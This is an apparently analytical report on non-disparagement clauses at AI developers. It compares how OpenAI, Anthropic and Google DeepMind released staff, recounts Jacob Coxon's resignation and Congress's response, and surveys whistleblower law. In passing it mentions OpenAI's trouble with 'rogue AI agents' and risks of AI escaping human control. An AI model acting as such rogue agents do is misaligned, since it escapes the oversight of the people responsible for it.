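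News reports also differ on what Google promised. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the company says it does not enforce the restrictions, which describes its practice so far. Breese reports that it will not enforce them, which is a promise. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google doesn't plan to enforce them, which would leave it free to do so later. A former employee deciding whether to give an interview would want to know which of these the executive said, and to have it in writing, since the executive was speaking to current staff.

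Google's reported change to new contracts concerns criticism, and nobody has reported that the company loosened its confidentiality agreements. The A.V. Club describes the change as removing "the NDA", which could be misread as allowing new staff to discuss confidential work.

Google's spokesperson told the Post that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and Google has internal channels where staff can report such concerns. But a lifelong ban on criticism does not encourage dialogue outside the company. Google had had good reason to check its British contracts since 2024, when OpenAI changed its policy and Anthropic said it was removing similar terms from contracts outside the United States.

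The number of people covered by the old clause is unknown. Breese describes it as an agreement signed by Google employees in general, while International Business Times refers to some employees in London. The narrower description fits the evidence better, because the Post had read one contract and the colleagues who found similar terms were British. British law protects some public-interest disclosures, including those by former employees, but not every public criticism.

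### What has happened at DeepMind since

On 1 December Steinhorn reported that Google was looking to amend the old contracts retroactively and credited Liguori's campaign. This would meet the staff's main demand and turn Google's assurance into a release. But Steinhorn quotes no confirmation from Google and gives no date or draft wording, so the report is evidence of a plan at most. Steinhorn also does not say whether the change would cover former employees or only current staff.

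DeepMind's London staff were meanwhile preparing to vote on whether a union should negotiate for about 1,200 employees. They wanted the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on technology that could let armies automate killing. Employees told Steinhorn that managers had been "timid" about opposing the union since Liguori spoke out. They also thought they had unusual leverage because the company would struggle to replace them.

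A recognised union could ask Google to remove the non-disparagement clause, though it might not succeed. According to the employees, DeepMind argues that they may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. If that argument succeeded, Google might also use it to refuse to negotiate over the clause. Staff could still put pressure on the company by threatening to leave, and losing researchers is reportedly a major worry for its human resources team.

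Liguori also told Steinhorn that, based on her research, no other leading AI developer has such a restrictive clause. This may be true of contracts in use in late 2026, but it is hard to check because most developers do not publish their contracts and some agreements forbid signers from mentioning them. It would not have been true in early 2024, before OpenAI dropped its own lifelong clause.

### Meta, Microsoft and xAI

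Meta is the only developer in this group known to have taken a former employee, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to arbitration under a non-disparagement clause. The wording of her agreement is public because of the dispute, but most signers' agreements never become public this way. Meta has not announced a release of past signers, and its board's 2022 statement to shareholders did not release them.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its US settlement and separation agreements would no longer stop people from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal, such as harassment or wage violations. At about the same time, a law restricting such terms was taking effect in Washington, Microsoft's home state, so the company would have had to make some of the change anyway. The pledge covers only workplace conduct that an employee believes to be illegal, so it would not help a Microsoft researcher who thought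 the company was releasing a dangerous but lawful model. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft asks departing AI staff to sign non-disparagement clauses.

There is no public record of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, either using non-disparagement clauses or promising not to. Its silence was weak evidence in early 2024, when a developer might never have thought about the question. After two well-publicised disputes at competitors, xAI's lawyers are less likely to have overlooked it, though the company may have nothing to announce because it never used the clauses.

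Outside comparisons of developers mostly assess whistleblowing policies, not non-disparagement clauses. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. AIWI, a whistleblower support group, has since assessed OpenAI's newer version in detail. But a developer could publish an excellent whistleblowing policy and still keep a lifelong ban on criticism in its employment contracts. To compare non-disparagement clauses, outsiders would need each company's standard hiring, severance and exit agreements.

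### The concessions compared

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all changed the terms of new agreements, but they differed in how far they released people who had already signed. Changing new agreements is easier for a company with something to hide, because new hires don't yet know anything damaging, while former employees may know a great deal.

A large company may have innocent reasons for treating past signers less generously. It may have used many versions of a contract in several countries, and its lawyers may want to review them before giving anything up. But OpenAI began emailing former employees six days after the first news report, so the paperwork need not take long. OpenAI was also under more pressure because it had threatened vested equity, which may explain its wider release better than any difference in how much the companies welcome criticism.

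| Developer | Clause | Money at stake | People covered | Form of concession | Trigger | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lifelong and secret, in exit agreements | Vested equity, sometimes worth millions | Most former employees; by its later account, all | Release for some and a non-enforcement promise for others; clause dropped from standard exit papers | Vox's reports in May 2024 | Mutual clauses, at least at first |
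| Anthropic | In severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside the US; at least one was secret | Severance pay | Anyone who had signed; number unknown | Non-enforcement promise and permission to disclose the clause; full release for at least one person; terms removed from standard agreements | The OpenAI scandal, then Habryka's accusation in summer 2024 | Promise limited to safety concerns |
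| Google DeepMind | Lifelong, in some UK employment contracts | The job itself on signing; the cost of a lawsuit after leaving | Former staff and new hires; number unknown | Non-enforcement statement for former staff; ban after employment removed for new hires | Liguori's public criticism and staff protests in autumn 2026, at least for the statement | Old contracts unchanged as of early December 2026; no promise reported for current staff who criticise |
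| Meta | Mutual but unequal, in Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement | Severance pay; Meta seeks $50,000 for each breach | No past signers known | None for past signers; Meta enforced the clause in 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| Microsoft | Not public for AI staff | Not public | People signing US settlement or separation agreements | Pledge not to restrict disclosure of conduct they believe illegal | Announced in June 2022, as a state law was taking effect | Criticism of lawful conduct |
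| xAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | None announced | None | Not applicable |

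## What free speech by staff costs a developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each given up some power to silence former staff. Giving up this power distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if criticism does real damage and harms careless developers more.

Criticism by staff can harm a developer in four ways. It can damage the company's reputation with customers and investors. It can lead to regulation or litigation when legislators or plaintiffs use what staff have said. It can make researchers harder to hire and keep, and it takes up executives' time. Unlike the loss of a customer, a new safety law usually affects every developer, whichever company's staff prompted it.

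### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more attention than any earlier resignation over AI safety. Coxon, a researcher, announced it in seven posts on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

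Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, quotes later posts in which Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary and objected to a private company starting the last stage of the race. Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

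Coxon did not accuse either company of breaking a rule. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not call their safety work fake either. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, whose researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He told Mills (2026) in the interview *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that it would have to cut corners later.

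Some coverage overstated his time at Anthropic. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says he spent three years "at the lab", but he told Mills he had worked there for four months. He left two months before his first Anthropic equity would have vested. He still held OpenAI equity, which would lose value if his criticism hurt the company.

By the next day his first post had more than 115 million views, according to Mills. Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million on 10 September, and paddo counted 169 million on 13 September. X can count the same person more than once, so these figures overstate the number of people who saw the post. Fortune's statement that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight is probably too strong.

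There is no public evidence that a non-disparagement clause bound Coxon, and both companies' stated policies make one unlikely. Both had begun removing the clauses from their standard agreements about two years before he moved from one company to the other. Anthropic had used them mainly in severance agreements, which companies rarely offer to people who resign. His contracts are not public, so he could have signed a non-standard agreement that included one.

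### Colleagues, the chief executive and Congress

Several people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two of Anthropic's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate".

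OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made a similar point the day before Coxon did. He warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and he expected developers to slow down voluntarily (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September arguing that developers should pace their work without halting it. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. So the criticism, or at least the subject, took up some of his time that week, though he may have already planned the essay.

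Congress responded more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from AI staff, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of a Senate committee that oversees the Commerce Department, said he was working on a bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote that Congress could not ignore AI, and another House Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, asked the Speaker to call a special session on it. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

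Some of this work was under way before Coxon resigned, though he may have made the bills more urgent. Thune told Reuters that his work on the legislation was already well advanced in July, and paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting his bill. Regulation can burden developers, but they sometimes support it. The day after Coxon's posts, OpenAI, which had had its own trouble with rogue AI agents, said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

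The damage to Anthropic's reputation is harder to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list but had no publicly traded shares at the time, so there was no share price to show how investors reacted. Some commentators were hostile. The author and computer scientist Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was more shocked by the replies from Anthropic's staff, starting with Hubinger's, than by the resignation. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, so releasing former staff from non-disparagement clauses does not cause that kind of criticism.

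Coxon also urged other researchers to think twice about their work, which could have made hiring harder. There is no public data on whether applications to Anthropic fell or resignations rose afterwards.

### Why Coxon had a larger audience than earlier critics

Two other researchers had given similar warnings when they left, but to far smaller audiences. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February 2026 and warned in a letter that "the world is in peril". According to Lichtenberg, the letter drew roughly a million views in 48 hours.

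Sharma's letter was less pointed than Coxon's posts. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Resigns, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’*, he wrote that organisations find it difficult to let their values govern what they do, and that he planned to study poetry. NE Herald's *'World in peril’* reports that many readers took the letter to mean that Anthropic had compromised on safety, though he had not quite written that. In the same period, an OpenAI researcher left over the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which Anthropic was mocking in its own commercials. A week after Sharma's letter, Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, treated the departures from both companies as a single story about safety.

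The posts by Leike, Sharma and Coxon averaged about 59 million views, using paddo's figure for Coxon, but the median was 6.1 million. A developer that releases its staff therefore accepts a high chance of modest criticism and a small chance of an enormous reaction. It would struggle to predict which resignation will cause the enormous reaction, let alone estimate the damage.

Commentators attribute Coxon's reach mostly to timing and to who joined in, and little to how Anthropic had behaved. Lichtenberg points to growing public opposition to data centres. In a recent poll, 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was good. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that earlier warnings failed to catch on, but that a summer of AI security incidents and scientific breakthroughs had made people more receptive by September. He also notes that Coxon had arranged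 an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal. Paddo gives more weight to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had written.

Lichtenberg also warns that large audiences can create an "availability cascade", the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for people finding a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with false claims as with true ones, so Coxon's 169 million views do not make him more credible than Sharma, though they do make his statements more damaging to Anthropic.

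### What former OpenAI staff have done since 2024

Former OpenAI staff have criticized the company not only on X but also to bodies with more power over it. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had gone for long periods with security gaps that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models.

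In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to accept a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. They argued that OpenAI would betray its mission if its non-profit gave up control of the company. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in charge, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If the brief contributed to that decision, it harmed a developer's interests more than anything else former staff have done. But Musk and several civic groups had also been fighting the plan, and the attorneys general had legal powers that the former employees lacked.

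The twelve included Jacob Hilton, whom OpenAI had released from his exit agreement, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had never signed one. Under the old agreement, Hilton would have risked losing his equity and being sued for damages by helping to write the brief. Kokotajlo would have been free to take part whatever OpenAI did in May 2024. He has remained one of the best-known critics of the industry, and his interview on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the day Coxon resigned.

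### The petition on pacing AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Korbak and two colleagues, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, say that 394 of the signatories, roughly a third, were from OpenAI. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" in this sense.

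This petition probably did not badly embarrass the signatories' employers, because OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic also signed it. The signatories were asking for rules that would bind every company, and staff could sign without accusing their own employer of anything. In another industry, a petition with a third as many signatories might badly embarrass their employers.

Releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements would not have made signing the petition safer either. The people signing still worked at the companies, so they mainly risked dismissal or a stalled career, and that risk depends on how managers behave from month to month. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had been normal at OpenAI until then. If they are right, a similar petition might attract fewer names from OpenAI now, even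 though the company has not brought back any non-disparagement clauses.

### Evidence from ordinary employers

Economists have had better data on ordinary employers, because several US states changed their laws while others did not. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr's study of Glassdoor reviews is the most useful for judging what silencing contracts had been hiding. An early version, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), used reviews from January 2015 to June 2021, with about 3.65 million in the main analysis.

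The laws took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020. California's was the broadest. It explicitly named non-disparagement agreements, covered every kind of unlawful act in the workplace and applied to existing contracts. New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment.

Sockin and colleagues combined three comparisons of ratings: before and after each law, between states with and without one, and between industries where non-disclosure agreements are common and those where they are rarer. Comparing states alone would have been misleading, because the states with these laws also passed laws against harassment that may have improved workplaces. If the agreements had been hiding bad experiences, ratings should have fallen most in the industries that used them most, and only where the law had changed. A survey of 33,000 workers provided the share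 under such agreements in each of 15 industries.

Their main estimate was:

*change in average rating = −0.270 × share of workers under a non-disclosure agreement*

In an industry where 60% of workers had signed the agreements, roughly the average, the laws lowered ratings by 0.16 stars on a one-to-five scale, or about 4.7% of the typical rating. The formula gives a drop of 0.11 stars for construction, where 41% had signed, and 0.19 for professional, scientific and technical services, where 70% had. It assumes that the laws would not affect ratings in an industry without the agreements.

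The extra criticism was also more detailed. Reviewers wrote about 8% more on the drawbacks of a job but no more on its advantages, and one-star reviews became 16% more common. Mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%, or by 24% in the published version that the Upjohn Institute summarises. Sockin and colleagues also found signs that workers filed more discrimination and workplace safety complaints with federal agencies, so the agreements may have protected employers from regulators as well as from bad reviews. The researchers think workers were reporting more of what had already happened rather than facing worse conditions.

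Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the effect to news coverage of the laws, which reminded people that such agreements existed. A developer that quietly emails a release to its former staff would not get this extra criticism, though one that does so during a scandal might.

Criticism from staff also reaches the press. In *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that companies affected by such laws appeared in the news more often, mostly in articles about legal issues and social responsibility. The articles were more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. The increase was mainly at companies with large workforces and a high media profile. AI developers employ fewer people than many large companies, but reporters follow them closely.

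Recruitment seems to be the only cost that fell. deHaan and colleagues found that companies filled vacancies faster after such laws. Workplace safety also improved, perhaps because employers that can no longer hide a problem have to fix it. The average employer may therefore have recovered some of what it lost from worse reviews.

The direction of these results probably carries over to AI developers: people say more when the legal risk of speaking falls, and most of what they add is negative. The size of the effect does not carry over, partly because the laws protected people who reported unlawful conduct, while most critics of AI developers object to lawful decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are also based in California, where the law already covered them. A release by either company would mainly free staff to criticize lawful decisions, which the economists did not study.

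Sockin and colleagues' data cover non-disclosure agreements in general. They could not separate the effects of bans on disclosure and bans on disparagement, which employers often put in the same contract. A developer that ends its non-disparagement clauses but keeps its confidentiality agreements should expect less new criticism than the study implies. Glassdoor reviews are also anonymous, whereas someone who warns the public about an AI developer usually has to give a name to be believed.

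### Do careless developers pay more?

Among ordinary employers, free speech by staff seems to hurt careless companies more than careful ones, since ratings fell mainly at companies that already had poor ones. But Holstead and colleagues found that press coverage grew most at prominent companies, which aren't necessarily careless. If both patterns hold for AI developers, a famous, careful developer might lose as much from releasing its staff from non-disparagement agreements as an obscure, careless one.

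The AI cases give little support to the idea that careless developers suffer more when their staff speak freely. According to Mills, people have traditionally seen Anthropic as more cautious than its competitors, yet headlines about the most widely read resignation named Anthropic as the employer. Coxon criticised OpenAI in the same sentence, after spending most of the three years there. Anthropic may have received more of the attention partly because a warning from inside a company known for caution is more surprising.

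The number of public critics a developer produces also depends on whom it hires. Suppose 200 people leave Calder, the invented developer, and 40% of them joined because they were worried about AI risk. Calder is careful, so only 5% of that group criticise it publicly, which makes four critics. A careless competitor also loses 200 people. Only 5% of them were worried about AI risk, but 20% of those speak out, which makes two critics. Calder has twice as many critics, even though its worried employees were a quarter as likely to find something to criticise.

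Something similar may apply to Anthropic, which recruits on its reputation for safety. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger of AI escaping human control, while still at school, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). But he does not appear to have been an outlier. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who was never the loudest critic. Lambert believes that a substantial group at the leading developers, perhaps not a majority, hold similar views. He also thinks that working at these companies, especially Anthropic, distorts employees' judgement of the risks, in which case the number of critics at a company partly reflects its culture.

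Criticism of the whole industry does even less to separate careful developers from careless ones. Coxon's main complaint was about the race, which no company can end by itself. If Congress responds with mandatory safety tests, a careless developer will pay more to comply than a careful one. That difference doesn't make releasing staff a credible signal, because a competitor's staff can prompt the same law even if the careless developer keeps all its own clauses. Its decision depends on the extra harm from releasing its own staff, which may be close to nothing for industry-wide criticism.

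Specific accusations could distinguish careless developers from careful ones. When a former OpenAI employee said that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it, the claim damaged the two companies that had skipped a step. A developer that had waited for approval would not be harmed by such a claim. But these accusations usually depend on non-public information, so a confidentiality agreement can still prevent them after the developer drops its non-disparagement clause.

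Open dissent can also benefit a company. Stanciuc credited Hubinger with stating his view honestly rather than pretending that Anthropic had the problem under control. A recruit who worries about AI risk might prefer an employer whose head of alignment research can write such things under his own name. Such warnings may also work as marketing. Sceptics have long suspected developers of talking about human extinction to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon anticipated that accusation when he wrote that his warning was not a marketing stunt.

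### Who would have spoken anyway?

Releasing staff from non-disparagement agreements harms a developer only through criticism that the agreements would have prevented. Suppose ten former employees criticise Calder in the year after it releases its staff. If eight of them would have spoken anyway, because they had refused to sign or were willing to risk a lawsuit, the release caused only the harm done by the other two. If each critic does equal harm, counting all ten would overstate the harm from the release by a factor of five.

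Few of the known cases clearly belong among the two.

| Who spoke | Position at the time | Did they need a release to speak? |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Had just left OpenAI | No: he posted before OpenAI released anyone |
| Hilton, in the brief of April 2025 | Former OpenAI researcher | Probably, given the risk to his equity |
| Kokotajlo, in the same brief and since | Former OpenAI researcher | No: he had refused to sign |
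| Sharma, February 2026 | Had just left Anthropic | Unknown, since his contracts are not public |
| The petition's signatories, July 2026 | Current staff | No: their main risk was dismissal |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Had just left Anthropic | Probably not, as a clause is unlikely to have bound him |
| Hubinger, Marks and Benton, September 2026 | Current Anthropic staff | No: their main risk was dismissal |

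Coxon's case is the hardest to classify. He probably had no clause to be released from, but that may be because both companies had dropped theirs two years earlier. Even under its old terms, Anthropic might never have asked him to sign one, since he resigned and no severance has been reported. OpenAI's old exit agreement would have been a bigger obstacle, because he still owned OpenAI equity. But he was prepared to leave Anthropic two months before his equity there vested, so he might have risked his OpenAI equity too. Sofia Liguori spoke out while her Google contract still contained a lifelong ban.

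Keeping the clauses can also produce criticism. OpenAI's worst week of press about its treatment of staff, in May 2024, was about its exit agreements, and Liguori made her non-disparagement clause part of her case against Google. A developer deciding whether to release people should weigh the harm it would avoid against the harm their criticism could do. For some companies, the release may prevent more harm than it causes.

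Silence is just as hard to interpret, because a former employee with nothing to criticise looks the same from outside as one who is afraid of losing friends or future jobs. The economists were able to deal with this by comparing millions of reviews across states, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't be compared with each other in this way because they began dropping their clauses within about two weeks of each other. Google may eventually provide a better test, since its lifelong ban seems to have applied to some British staff but not to their American colleagues. Outsiders could check whether criticism rises faster from London than from California, but as of early December 2026 the new terms were too recent to tell.

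## Whether a developer can take the freedom back

A careless developer risks less by letting former staff criticise it if it can silence them again after the first bad headline. A former employee with savings in the company's equity may also keep quiet if she thinks future managers could sue her over an interview she gives now.

### Six forms of concession

The table runs from the concession that is easiest to undo to the one that is hardest.

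| Form | Who can undo it | What a former employee could plead | What a cautious person would still fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public remark, such as a chief executive's post | The company, with another remark | Estoppel, if the remark was a clear promise and she relied on it | That a court would not read it as a promise |
| A non-enforcement promise | The company, usually by giving notice | Waiver or estoppel | New managers, or a dispute about which topics the promise covers |
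| A changed template for new hires | The company, for anyone it has not yet hired | Her own contract, if she joined on the new terms | A request to sign the old terms later |
| An individual written release | The company and the employee together | The release | Similar clauses in other documents |
| A contractual right to speak | The company and the employee together | The contract, and she could also sue for breach of it | Punishment under some other pretext |
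| A statute | The legislature, and to some extent courts and agencies | The statute, which overrides the contract | That her report or its recipient does not qualify |

A public remark ranks lowest because it is often unclear whether the company has promised anything. In May 2024 Sam Altman wrote that any former OpenAI employee worried about an old agreement could contact him and the company would fix it. Because this was an offer to act later, someone who read the post and gave an interview that evening would still have been bound by her non-disparagement clause.

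A developer can easily reverse a change to its employment contract template for future staff, but not for anyone who has already signed the new version. Suppose Calder, the invented developer, drops its non-disparagement clause in March, hires Joan in June and restores the clause in September. Joan's contract still has no clause, and Calder needs her agreement to add one. A colleague who joined in February still has the clause, because changing the template didn't change existing contracts.

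A written release ends an employee's duty not to disparage the company but gives the employee no new right. Calder could release Joan and still leave her out of its next share sale because she criticised it. A contractual right to speak would be a promise by Calder not to restrict or punish her criticism, and she could sue if it broke that promise. The non-disparagement principle in the Right to Warn letter would give employees this right if a company wrote it into their contracts.

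Joan could still sell the right back, just as Schelling's house buyer could cancel his bet. Calder could make this harder by promising that no later agreement will override the right unless Joan has had her own lawyer. If Calder punished her for using the right, she would also have to prove that this was the reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a court might also struggle to.

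Statutes are generally the most durable protection because a company cannot repeal them and employees usually cannot waive them. But most of the relevant statutes cover only a few kinds of reports to a few recipients, while a release permits everything the clause had banned. Some legal protections also depend on how an agency interprets an old law, and that interpretation can change when the agency's members do. A signed release may therefore be more durable for ordinary public criticism.

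### What a former employee could plead in court

If a company sues over criticism it had said it would tolerate, the former employee's best defence is a signed release. Courts may ask whether she gave the company anything in return, because many promises bind only as part of an exchange. But under California's civil code, a written release ends an obligation even if the company received nothing for it. English law usually requires either an exchange or a deed, a document that the company signs with particular formalities. A former Google DeepMind engineer in London who wanted to be sure would ask for a deed.

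Beth Barnes had a different doubt about the email OpenAI sent her. Her exit agreement required both sides to sign any amendment. OpenAI could reply that a company can give up its own right without amending the agreement, which is probably correct. But it could have settled the question by asking each person to sign the email and return it.

Without a release, she could plead waiver, meaning that the company knowingly gave up its right to enforce the clause. Courts look for clear words or conduct. OpenAI told some people that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", but a company can say this truthfully and later change its mind. A company can also often withdraw a waiver for the future by giving reasonable notice.

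Estoppel stops someone from going back on a promise after another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer if it were broken. Suppose Calder promises not to enforce its non-disparagement clause against safety criticism. Joan gives an interview in March, and Calder withdraws the promise in June. Calder would struggle to win a claim over the March interview, because Joan was relying on the promise when she spoke, but she would have little protection for an interview in July.

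The March interview would still worry Joan, because it remains a breach under a non-enforcement promise. A company generally has four years to sue for breach of a written contract in California and six in England. If Calder sued during that time, Joan would need to win the argument about estoppel. If Calder had released her instead, the interview would not have been a breach.

Estoppel gives uneven protection when applied to the actual concessions. Anthropic's promise is in writing, comes from a founder and is addressed to the people who signed, so a signer would have a good case if they had criticised the company over safety, but not if they had criticised its treatment of customers. Google's assurance is weaker, because news reports disagree on whether the executive was describing past practice, stating a plan or making a promise. It also came after Sofia Liguori had begun to criticise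 the company, so she could not have relied on it when she first spoke.

A former employee with a good defence may also have to pay lawyers and stay quiet while she waits for a full hearing. The interim order against Sarah Wynn-Williams was still in force after more than twenty months, although the emergency arbitrator had decided only that Meta was likely to win. Under OpenAI's old exit agreement, a former employee who lost could have owed the company's legal fees as well.

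### Past staff, future staff and published criticism

A developer that releases every former employee can still ask current and departing employees to sign a new clause. In much of the United States, an employer may dismiss someone who refuses new terms, and many state courts treat continued employment as enough in return for signing them. Former employees are harder to pressure because they usually need nothing more from the company.

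Former staff who hold equity are the main exception, since they have to sign papers to sell it, and a company could put a new non-disparagement clause in those papers. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) advises companies to check tender documents, as well as employment and severance agreements, for terms that could deter whistleblowers. A former employee might also be asked to sign a new clause if she settled a dispute or came back as a consultant.

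The difference between past and future staff matters more as time passes. People who left OpenAI in 2024 can speak freely about the company as it was then, but they have not seen the models it is testing now. If a developer brought the clauses back only for staff who leave in future, it would keep its promise to everyone it had released, but within a few years nobody with recent knowledge would be free to criticise it.

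A developer cannot undo criticism that someone has already published. The order against Wynn-Williams required her to retract earlier critical comments as far as she could, but her publisher kept selling the book. Taking the freedom back therefore protects a developer only from future criticism. It might also hurt the developer, because if a company withdrew a promise from several hundred people, some of them would probably tell reporters. That risk makes a company more likely to keep even a legally weak promise, though the effect is smaller if the company has few former staff or the press has lost interest.

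### How far the law limits the clauses

A company cannot use a contract to override certain legal protections, whether or not it has released employees from non-disparagement agreements. The main protections differ in whom they cover and where a person may take a concern.

| Law | Status | Who is protected | Who may receive the report | Does it cover dangers that break no law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
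| US securities Rule 21F-17 | In force since 2011 | Anyone | Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission | No |
| US labour-board ruling on severance terms | Decided in 2023; under challenge | Employees who are not supervisors | Anyone, including the press, on working conditions | Only as a matter of working conditions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Only if the risk is catastrophic |
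| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, still pending in August 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" and the response was inadequate |
| EU whistleblower directive | In national laws; extended to the AI Act from August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | The employer and public authorities; the public in limited cases | Generally not |
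| UK protected disclosures | In force since 1999 | Current and former workers | The employer, lawyers and listed regulators; others, including the press, on stricter conditions | Yes, if they threaten someone's health or safety |

### The securities rule and the complaint about OpenAI

Rule 21F-17 prohibits "any action to impede" a person from contacting staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to. The rule covers both private and listed companies. It would help an AI researcher who believed her employer had misled investors about its safety testing, but only if she took the matter to the SEC.

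On 1 July 2024 Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers, wrote to the SEC's chair about a complaint they had filed. His firm listed four alleged violations in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024). The firm alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. It also alleged that staff had to keep quiet about agreements that themselves broke securities law, and had to give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers.

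The exit agreement OpenAI used in 2024 contained an exception for government agencies. If the first allegation is right, it must concern other documents or earlier versions. The allegation about rewards fits that agreement better, since signers gave up money an agency might recover for them.

Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one and make it tell past and current staff about their rights. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has campaigned for whistleblowers for decades, then wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had sought its permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023. Neither the answers nor any SEC decision on the complaint is public.

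A later case under the rule gives some idea of how the SEC might treat OpenAI. In May 2026 the retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over 148 severance agreements in which departing staff gave up their right to SEC rewards. According to Debevoise, this was the SEC's first settlement of its kind since January 2025. Foot Locker had started removing the term before the SEC contacted it, and there was no known case of it enforcing the term. The SEC still found a violation, because the term could discourage people from reporting even if the company never enforced it.

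A promise not to enforce the agreement has the same weakness, because a former employee who rereads her contract may not know about the promise or may not trust it. But the fine was only $1,000 per agreement. If OpenAI had used such a term with 500 people, a fine at that rate would have totaled $500,000, which would hardly deter a company then valued at about $80 billion.

Kohn's firm also cited the Defend Trade Secrets Act, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*. Since 2016 that law has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. It does not protect giving the same secret to a journalist.

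### US labour law and severance agreements

The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law in private companies, has gone further on severance agreements. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), it ruled that an employer breaks the law by offering an agreement with a broad non-disparagement or confidentiality clause, even if the employee refuses to sign. The ruling rests on employees' right to discuss their working conditions and act together to improve them. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains that this right belongs to all employees who are not supervisors, including those without a union.

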